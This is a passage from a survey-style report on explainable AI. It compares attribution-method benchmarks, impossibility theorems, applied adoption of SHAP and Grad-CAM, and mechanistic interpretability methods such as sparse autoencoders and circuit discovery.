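None of the six faithfulness metrics tested worked consistently across two networks trained on ImageNet photographs and one trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Pixel flipping, a form of the deletion metric, ranked random noise highly on one type of network. Another metric, which checks whether the network's confidence rises as more important pixels are added, ranked a central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

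The rankings also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random values. For pixel flipping, the rank correlation between some pairs of replacements was below 0.2. Selectivity, a metric that deletes whole patches, gave much more consistent rankings, with correlations above 0.85. But it was also one of the metrics that ranked random noise well, so consistency alone does not make a metric valid.

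### Do rankings carry over to other models and data?

If a ranking from one network held for others, developers could look up the best method instead of testing for themselves. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly hold within one type of data, changing little between image datasets or between image networks. The exceptions were class activation maps, which varied with the network, and LRP, which behaved differently on convolutional networks and transformers.

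Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets. It deleted either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first, which made 26 test cases in all. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong:

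| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of deletion | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation, for example, did very well with a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but came third from last with the same network design on photographs of food. Duan and colleagues also found no strong correlations when they used ROAD in four of the cases. But rankings stayed almost the same between late stages of a single training run, so the changes between networks are probably not just measurement noise.

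The threshold of 0.8 is hard to meet with only eight methods. If one method drops four places and the four below it each move up one, the correlation is 0.76. The choice of methods may also explain part of the conflict with LATEC. All eight in Meta-Rank work by passing a signal backward through the network, and small differences can reorder methods that score similarly. LATEC included LIME and Kernel SHAP, which did badly on most image metrics and so helped keep the rankings alike. LATEC also combined many metrics before comparing, which smooths out changes that a single deletion test would reveal.

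Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels to photographs of 224 by 224. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT SHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On the digits, DeepLIFT, which takes less computation, won on a majority of images by almost every metric. These datasets differ far more than LATEC's image datasets do, and Klein and colleagues expected rankings to transfer only between data of similar size and character. The results from Gevaert and colleagues are therefore compatible with LATEC's. Meta-Rank is harder to reconcile with LATEC, because all of Meta-Rank's datasets contained ordinary-sized images.

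Despite these conflicts, the benchmarks agree on some points. Duan and colleagues combined their 26 rankings into a leaderboard based on how often each method beat the others. Gradient times input came first, followed by integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In LATEC these three had mean ranks of 7.1, 7.5 and 7.5 on images, ahead of guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and LRP. All three multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference, so they give a low score to a pixel that already resembles the reference. Deleting that pixel changes little if the tester fills it with a similar colour. Some of the three methods' success may come from this match between method and metric.

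### The disagreement problem

People who explain models for a living seldom encounter these rankings at work, but they do encounter conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Nearly all of them considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They worried when methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

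Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

Which methods agreed is more informative than the average agreement. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair estimates how the output responds to a small change in the input, while the second estimates how much a feature contributed compared with a reference. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same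 patches, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

In an online study, data scientists and researchers had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical reason for these troubles. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a person who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature changed a little. For example, would a higher income raise an applicant's score or lower it? Their main theorem has four premises:

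1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the reference output.
2. The method is linear. By this they mean that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the reference values lie outside the range the person cares about.
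4. The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two premises. Suppose the person uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rises" and "falls". Let p be the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models that rise, and q the lowest among all models that fall. The theorem states that

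p + q ≤ 1

for every possible decision rule. Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, so no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). One possible model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 1, but near the input the first is rising and the second is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a model can be found for any combination of score and local behaviour. The loan example has the same problem, because integrated gradients return (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) whether the bank accepts either proof or requires both, although a small change to one proof matters only if the bank requires both.

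This is a worst-case result, and trained models might rarely behave this way. But Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x where a is drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images every method was near chance, but that test treated single pixels as features, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

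*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which presents a rival impossibility result, dismisses the theorem as unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a highly nonlinear model. It argues that failures on simple functions with one group of correlated features are more troubling. This objection is only partly fair, because the models in the proof need just a few linear pieces, as the one-feature example shows, and the random curves are even simpler.

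Other theorems set different limits on explanations. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) covers explanations that, like LIME's, approximate a complex model with a simple one. However accurate such an explanation is around one input, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the complex model and the best simple one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single predictions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, even when the provider is honest. Both results still allow good explanations of models that are simple enough, or of behaviour in a small enough region.

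Bilodeau and colleagues could still rank methods once they had fixed a task. They proved that for small enough changes, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that matters from one that doesn't, while complete and linear methods cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

### Different quantities

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement is to be expected. A gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities, so they have no reason to match, and asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. They advise researchers to check, before reporting a disagreement, that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and reference, treat missing features in the same way, and have run long enough to be accurate. They count only the differences that remain after these checks as real disagreement.

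This explains the results of Krishna and colleagues well, since the methods that agreed were mostly those that estimate similar things. But Sarpong and Commey are wrong to cite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. The theorem limits what a person can infer from complete and linear scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical answers for both versions of the loan formula, but neither distinguishes the two banks.

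The argument can also excuse too much disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that a single method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change. For example, enlarging the grey square used for occlusion can shift the highlighted area. One could say that each size of square measures a different quantity, but a user who picked the size arbitrarily has not chosen a question to answer. Guided backpropagation has a different problem. It can give different scores for the same function depending on how the network computes it, so it is hard to name any quantity of the function that it measures.

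*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and concludes that researchers should test with several, because results from one method can't support a general claim that a model's explanations are stable. In its experiments, stability varied by only 1.3% between methods for one image network but fell by 17.3% for another.

### Is a single ranking impossible?

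The theorems do not rule out a ranking, but which method is best depends on what the scores are for. In the loan example, occlusion suits the applicant who wants to leave out one document, and Shapley values suit the auditor who wants to divide the 1.3. Even for the auditor, only axioms can settle how to divide the total.

Specifying what an attribution will be used for can also make an attribution method unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a well-defined question, running the model many times with altered inputs can beat more complex methods. With three documents there are only eight possible applications, so the bank could run the model on all of them. A photograph has far too many combinations of pixels to test them all, so approximations and benchmarks that compare them are still useful there.

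Even for a fixed use, the best method can vary with the model and dataset. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise developers to run their own benchmark, with random scores as a simple baseline. They suggest trying many metrics on a few images, dropping the inconsistent and redundant ones, and then comparing the best methods in detail. When they followed this procedure on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepLIFT SHAP on most of the remaining metrics but clearly lost on two, which measured how quickly the output fell as whole regions were removed and how few pixels had to be removed to change the prediction. A developer who cares about either would choose DeepLIFT SHAP, if the extra computing time is acceptable.

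## Did the tests change which attribution methods people use?

The usage data show little sign that the tests changed which attribution methods people use. In applied research from 2024 to 2026, researchers mostly chose a method by the type of data, using Grad-CAM for images and SHAP for tables. Few applied papers test the explanations they show. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes mainly from reviews of single fields, which record what people used but not whether a test influenced them.

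### Grad-CAM for images, SHAP for tables

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that explained a model's output. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies that used ordinary photographs, 47 of which included an explanation method. The table compares these with two reviews in which no paper used Grad-CAM, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. Some papers used several methods, and others used none of these three methods.

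| Field | Papers with explanations | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 61 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Oral cancer photographs | 47 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy-lifestyle data | 22 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Palliative care | 61 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

In palliative care, the most common method was to rank features by their importance to the model as a whole, without explaining individual predictions. Forty-five papers used this method, which is simpler than any of the three.

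Finance is similar. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports survey responses from 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explainability method, and the most popular were overall feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is usually used on tabular data, was the most common type of model, with 32% of all uses.

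Breast cancer studies also tend to use SHAP with tree-based models. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (2024) reports that 13 of 30 studies used SHAP. Nine of the 13 applied it to XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, and none applied it to a deep network.

The preference is less lopsided among people who work with text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists from companies and universities. Eight mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME, and six mentioned gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

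Applied researchers have also rarely used most of the variants that method developers produced. Dozens of class activation maps followed Grad-CAM, but in dental research Al-Hammad and colleagues list 36 uses of Grad-CAM, two of Grad-CAM++, one of Score-CAM and none of Ablation-CAM.

### What happened to the methods that failed, and to one that did well

Guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test in 2018 and did badly in most of the tests that followed. It doesn't appear among the methods that Al-Hammad and colleagues list, as one would expect if the tests had ended its use. But plain gradients are also rare, even though they passed the scrambling test. Only four of the dental studies list "saliency maps", a label that often means plain gradients but could also include some guided backpropagation. Two list integrated gradients. Grad-CAM may have displaced most other methods regardless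 of their test results. All the dental studies date from 2022 or later, so they can't show how common guided backpropagation was before the test.

LIME and Kernel SHAP scored poorly on images in LATEC, the large 2024 benchmark, and few of the image papers in the table used LIME or any form of SHAP. But many of those papers came out before LATEC or soon after it, so the benchmark probably had little influence on which methods they used.

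Some applied researchers consult comparisons, but whether they adopt a method can depend on which comparison they read. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* chose Grad-CAM and LIME over SHAP because they gave more stable and accurate results in its first experiments. It also cites earlier comparisons that favour the two, including one of ten methods on remote sensing images. LATEC, however, ranked LIME last on images.

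LATEC did not test tabular data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark closer to the everyday use of these methods in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, which describes LIME and SHAP as a very popular first choice for clinical models. They trained three networks on hospital records for each of three tasks, such as predicting death or the length of a stay. They then removed the features that each method scored as relevant or irrelevant and measured how far the prediction fell.

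Integrated gradients beat LIME in all nine combinations of network and task, and Kernel SHAP in seven. LIME did worse than random scores in three combinations, while Kernel SHAP always did better. Both methods were also slow. Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in one task would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Fan and colleagues recommend against using either for deep clinical models. They gave LIME only 200 altered versions of each input, which may have hurt its scores, but using more would have made it slower.

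This result is too recent to have had a visible effect, and it covers only deep networks. The SHAP package has a separate and much faster algorithm for tree ensembles, so a paper that reports "SHAP" for XGBoost is probably not using the version that scored badly.

LATEC recommended Expected Gradients as a first choice for images, but none of the dental studies lists it by name. Klein and colleagues note that it is also called Gradient SHAP, and some papers credit it to Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper. A review could therefore count its users under "SHAP", so the counts can't show whether the recommendation had any effect.

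Citation counts would not settle these cases either, because papers cite methods they reject as well as methods they use. Fan and colleagues, for example, cite both LIME and SHAP.

### Why SHAP and Grad-CAM lasted

An early start alone does not explain the success of SHAP and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and LRP are older than both, and integrated gradients came out in the same year as SHAP.

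Good software may have helped SHAP more. Its developers released a new version in March 2026, according to CERN's *shap 0.51.0* (2026), and DepScope's *shap* page lists about 3.3 million downloads a week. That is nearly double the 7.5 million a month on ClickPy's *shap* page, which dates from an earlier version. The two sites may count downloads differently, though. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because automated systems may install the same package repeatedly.

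LIME is a problem for this explanation. piwheels' *lime* page lists no release after June 2020, yet DepScope's *lime* page still lists about 113,000 downloads a week. Captum is a library for the PyTorch deep learning framework, with integrated gradients and many other methods. Its developers updated it in March 2025, but DepScope's *captum* page lists only about 108,000 downloads a week. An unmaintained package can evidently keep its users for years, and putting better-scoring methods in a well-known library doesn't guarantee people will choose them, though Captum's total can't show which of its methods people run.

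*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* attributes the dominance of SHAP and Grad-CAM to their broad compatibility and intuitive pictures. Compatibility explains SHAP's dominance well. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and methods such as integrated gradients are useless on it. A bank with a gradient-boosting model can't switch to those methods, however well they score in tests on photographs. But LIME also works with any model, and SHAP has about 30 times as many downloads, so something else must also contribute to SHAP's popularity. Compatibility explains Grad-CAM's dominance less well because Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, though most networks for medical images have had one.

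Ease of reading is a more plausible explanation for the use of Grad-CAM. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that researchers often used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ because the heatmaps are easy to visualise. A coarse patch of colour over a lung is easier to read than thousands of scattered pixels, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

Habit probably matters as well. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM "the de facto standard for medical images" and uses it to check a model. Once reviewers and readers expect a method, an applied researcher takes some risk by choosing another.

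Of these explanations, the match between SHAP and tabular data has the most support, since it appears in finance and in several areas of medicine. It is still a correlation, and reviews of published papers can't show why researchers chose a method. There were too few interviews with language specialists to separate the causes.

### Do applied papers test their explanations?

In December 2022, Le, Nauta and colleagues searched for software that tests explanations. Their paper, *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, lists 17 toolkits with at least one evaluation metric. Eleven supported images and nine supported tables, so both Grad-CAM users and SHAP users had tests they could run. Quantus covered the most aspects of explanation quality and was the only toolkit with a test that randomises a network's weights. Captum was far more popular but had only two metrics, one for faithfulness and one for stability.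 The SHAP and LIME packages were not among the 17.

The toolkits did not always agree on the numbers. Le and colleagues compared versions of a metric called infidelity, which checks whether the scores φ predict the change in output when a tester subtracts a random disturbance I from the input:

infidelity = average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

A lower result is better. They ran the metric on one image of a handwritten digit, using each program's default settings.

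| Program | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four programs ranked the methods in the same order, but their values differed by factors of thousands because they used different default disturbances. A reader who saw 5,735 in one paper and 2.36 in another might think the second explanation was far better, even though both values could describe the same map. Le and colleagues therefore advise comparing values only within one toolkit and reporting its version and settings.

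Few people seem to use these tools. Quantus had 1,385 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones, according to its pepy.tech page, while SHAP had 12.3 million over a period of the same length, according to its pypilb.vercel.app page. The ratio of almost 9,000 to 1 exaggerates the neglect of testing, because a testing toolkit will have fewer users than a method and a researcher can write a deletion test without a toolkit.

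Reviews of applied papers are better evidence but just as discouraging. Of the 61 dental studies in Al-Hammad and colleagues' review, 56 checked whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, usually by eye. In 28, clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations. None tested faithfulness, and only one measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations.

Rigorous evaluation of explanations is also rare in computer security. *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks* sorted the studies it reviewed by how they evaluated explanations of models that detect attacks on connected devices. In 117 studies, or 90.6%, the researchers looked at the explanations and made subjective claims about which features mattered. Five studies used rigorous metrics such as faithfulness or stability, and none brought in security analysts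 for a controlled evaluation. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* found five studies with a formal technical evaluation, and one of those five measured faithfulness.

A study can apply several attribution methods without testing any of them. One study in *Explainable AI in healthcare* applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to a classifier trained on 12,446 kidney scans and suggested that the explanations could help clinicians accept the classifier. It measured the classifier's performance but not the faithfulness or stability of any explanation.

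Even researchers who test explanations with users rarely compare methods. Of the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 55 used a single method, 23 combined several in one system, and only four compared methods with each other.

Of the papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods, 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Applied papers appear to do much less, even though most of them could draw on the later criticism. The reviews define evaluation differently, but the dental studies' figure of zero is poor under any definition. Many applied papers also use no explanation method, so they have no explanations to evaluate. Only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used one.

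### What did change

Reviewers in applied fields now repeat the warnings from machine learning. Al-Hammad and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and later critical studies from medical imaging, and point out that frequent use of Grad-CAM doesn't establish that it suits dental images. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that heatmaps can be unstable and may highlight regions that merely correlate with a diagnosis.

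The criticism also appears in papers that present medical systems. *StoneXAI-Net*, which describes a system for finding kidney stones in CT scans, says that researchers in its field demonstrate explanations without assessing them. Such statements may be an early sign of better reporting, but the dental studies suggest that practice has not yet changed.

Some business researchers make a different mistake, which better attribution scores would not fix: they treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found this mistake in about 42.5% of them, for example in claims about what makes customers leave. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model described earlier would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a reader would be badly wrong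 to conclude that asthma lowers a patient's actual risk.

Wang and colleagues also tested the practice on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. The explanations were often right on average but sometimes far off, even when the model predicted well. Correlated features were the main cause, since equally accurate models could rely on different ones. When equally accurate models gave different explanations, those explanations were less likely to match the real relationships. The researchers recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

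Research effort may be moving away from new ways to score pixels and table columns, but the evidence is thin. In ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, the notes for Captum's 2025 version give most prominence to influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model, and also mention improved attribution for the prompts of large language models. But Captum is only one library, and new class activation maps were still appearing in November 2026. Without yearly counts of new attribution methods, we can't tell how far the effort has shifted. Researchers have also found new uses for some older methods, such as applying integrated gradients inside language models to search for circuits.

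## How did methods multiply in mechanistic interpretability?

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his research on circuits from saliency maps, which were drawing increasing criticism. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), this research began with image networks and switched to language models in 2021. Methods soon multiplied in this field too, mainly in two areas: sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler parts, and circuit discovery, which searches for the components behind a particular behaviour.

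### Sparse autoencoders and their variants

For every word it reads, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single entry in the list, or neuron, is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them again. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up learned directions dᵢ and a constant c:

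ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Researchers call each zᵢ a latent and hope that it stands for one recognisable concept, such as "written in French". The original design applies a ReLU to the encoder's output, so no latent is negative, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Researchers actually want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. But training follows slopes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

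The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) underestimate feature values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single feature whose true value is 1. If the penalty's weight λ is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, where z is the SAE's estimate. The loss is lowest at z = ½, which is half the true value.

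Most of the later designs avoid this penalty or limit its effects:

- **Gated** SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the decision.
- **TopK** SAEs keep the k largest latents for each word and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a threshold for every latent and set any value below it to zero. Their penalty is on L0 itself, and training uses an approximate slope.
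- **BatchTopK** SAEs keep the B × k largest latents across a batch of B words, so some words can have more active latents than others.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs select latents as BatchTopK does but have a different training target. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct h on their own, and so must the first m₂, and so on. *VFUSE* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum of these reconstruction errors, Σ wᵢ‖h − ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾‖².

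Some of these designs are similar. For example, suppose an encoder produces the values in the top row for four latents on two words.

| Rule | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| No rule yet | 5, 3, 2, 0.4 | 4, 0.6, 0.3, −1 |
| ReLU | 5, 3, 2, 0.4 | 4, 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

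TopK drops a 2 from the first word but keeps a 0.6 on the second, because each word must have exactly two active latents. BatchTopK avoids this and gives the same result as JumpReLU, since the smallest value it keeps works like a threshold. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the Gated encoder, in the form they used, is also a JumpReLU encoder. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from one formula with different sparsity penalties, and proposes another variant.

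### What the SAE papers measured

SAE researchers compared their methods with older ones more regularly than early saliency researchers did. They usually reported L0 (the average number of active latents) and some measure of fidelity. An SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by activating more latents, so a new design has to improve the trade-off between the two.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. At typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. The researchers also asked expert raters to judge latents without knowing which design each came from. The raters found the two designs about equally interpretable, but the study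 was too small to show whether either was better.

The fidelity measure was also too easy to score well on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used "loss recovered", which replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how much worse the model predicts text. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. Zeros damage predictions so much that even a poor SAE can get a high score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that its largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this kind of scale, but that GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

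Gao and colleagues introduced TopK SAEs for language models and compared them with ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs. TopK had a better trade-off than ReLU and ProLU and was comparable to Gated. The researchers also reduced the number of dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, but only 7% did in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

They warned that the trade-off was not the real goal. An infinitely wide SAE could have a direction for every possible activation, so it could reconstruct them all perfectly with one active latent per word, but it would explain nothing. They therefore added other tests, such as whether any single latent could predict the labels in 61 datasets on subjects like sentiment and language. This test is closer to what people want from an SAE, but they acknowledged that it assumes researchers know which features a model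 should have.

Later comparisons often had mismatched conditions. The paper that introduced JumpReLU reported better reconstruction than earlier designs at matched sparsity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) objects that the matching was loose, because the JumpReLU paper used the trained SAEs closest to a target L0, and some of those differed significantly in sparsity. The objection comes from a paper with a rival method, but it is reasonable because a small difference in L0 can account for a small difference in reconstruction.

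Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, found that papers comparing Gated and TopK SAEs differed in how they matched the number of latents, measured fidelity and handled dead latents, so the ranking depended on the protocol. Gated SAEs and end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, each reportedly halved the number of active latents compared with ReLU SAEs, but Shi and colleagues found no matched comparison of the two.

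Results also conflicted for transcoders, a relative of SAEs that predicts a layer's output from its input. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three small models, while the paper on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, found them strictly worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both papers acknowledged that tuning could be partly responsible, because researchers tend to refine the training recipe for their own method.

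Matryoshka SAEs were introduced with evidence that they reduce a specific fault, absorption. Suppose one latent means "starts with S" and another means "the word *short*". Both should be active on "short", but each active latent counts against sparsity, so the SAE may leave the general one inactive. In a test on first letters in Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. This is a large improvement, but on a narrow test, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained to play board games, where researchers know some of the features an SAE should find.

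Barez and colleagues say that new designs appear faster than researchers can study and replicate the existing ones. Two SAEs of the same design can also learn quite different latents if they start from different random weights, and few researchers comparing designs check whether the designs differ by more than this. SAEBench, a benchmark released in 2025, evaluated several designs with the same tests.

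### From activation patching to automated search

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The basic tool for finding one is activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its output.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that has a different answer, and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the altered prompt.
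4. Measure how much the output changes.

In the best-known example, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and researchers measure how much higher the model scores it than "John". Attention heads are components that move information between words. If patching one head removes the difference in scores, that head probably matters for the task.

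Activation patching works like occlusion inside the network, so redundancy can make its results misleading too. In the loan formula, g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, the number of proofs of income, s = x₁ + x₂, can stand for an internal activation. It is 2 for the full application and 0 for the empty file. Patching s = 0 into the full application lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, which correctly shows that s matters. Patching only x₁ = 0 into the full application changes nothing, because the other proof is enough. But patching x₁ = 1 from the full application into the empty file raises the output from 0 to 1. So the same proof can look useless or decisive, depending on the direction of the patch. Researchers also have to choose the altered prompt and the measure of change.

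GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and many more connections, so searching for a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a program called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the program deletes the connection. The connections that remain form the circuit. Other people can repeat this procedure exactly, which is much harder with a search by hand. But each connection requires another run of the model, and the threshold determines how large the circuit is.

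Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the effect of patching it on the output measure m is roughly

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once, but it has the same weakness as plain gradients. In the loan example, the true effect of patching s is −1, but the output is flat at s = 2, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Averaging the gradient between s = 2 and s = 0, as integrated gradients would, gives the correct value, (0 − 2) × ½ = −1. Some later variants of attribution patching use this fix. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that gradient attribution thus became a standard tool in a field that had defined itself against saliency maps.

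Marks and colleagues combined circuits with SAEs by searching for groups of latents instead of whole heads. In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct also made the model break down.

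### Hand-picked examples and one small task

Early researchers often interpreted a neuron or latent by reading the sentences that activated it most and describing what they had in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this practice on the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for individual coordinates of the model's activations and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. The samples were small, but the results leave little doubt that people can find a convincing pattern in a direction that has no special role in the model.

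Automated descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues report a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well on an existing automated test, because the test gave too much weight to identifying when the feature was active and too little to avoiding false positives.

The Mary and John task became an informal benchmark in circuit research. Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for it by hand, so researchers could check whether an automated search recovered the same heads. Makelov and colleagues later used the task to evaluate SAEs. A shared task makes methods easier to compare, but a circuit found by hand isn't ground truth. If an automated search finds an extra head, either the search is wrong or Wang and colleagues missed it. The task also involves only one sentence pattern, one small model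 and one predicted word, so a method could do well on it and still fail on longer text. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, covers more tasks and models.

### Forums, companies and shared models

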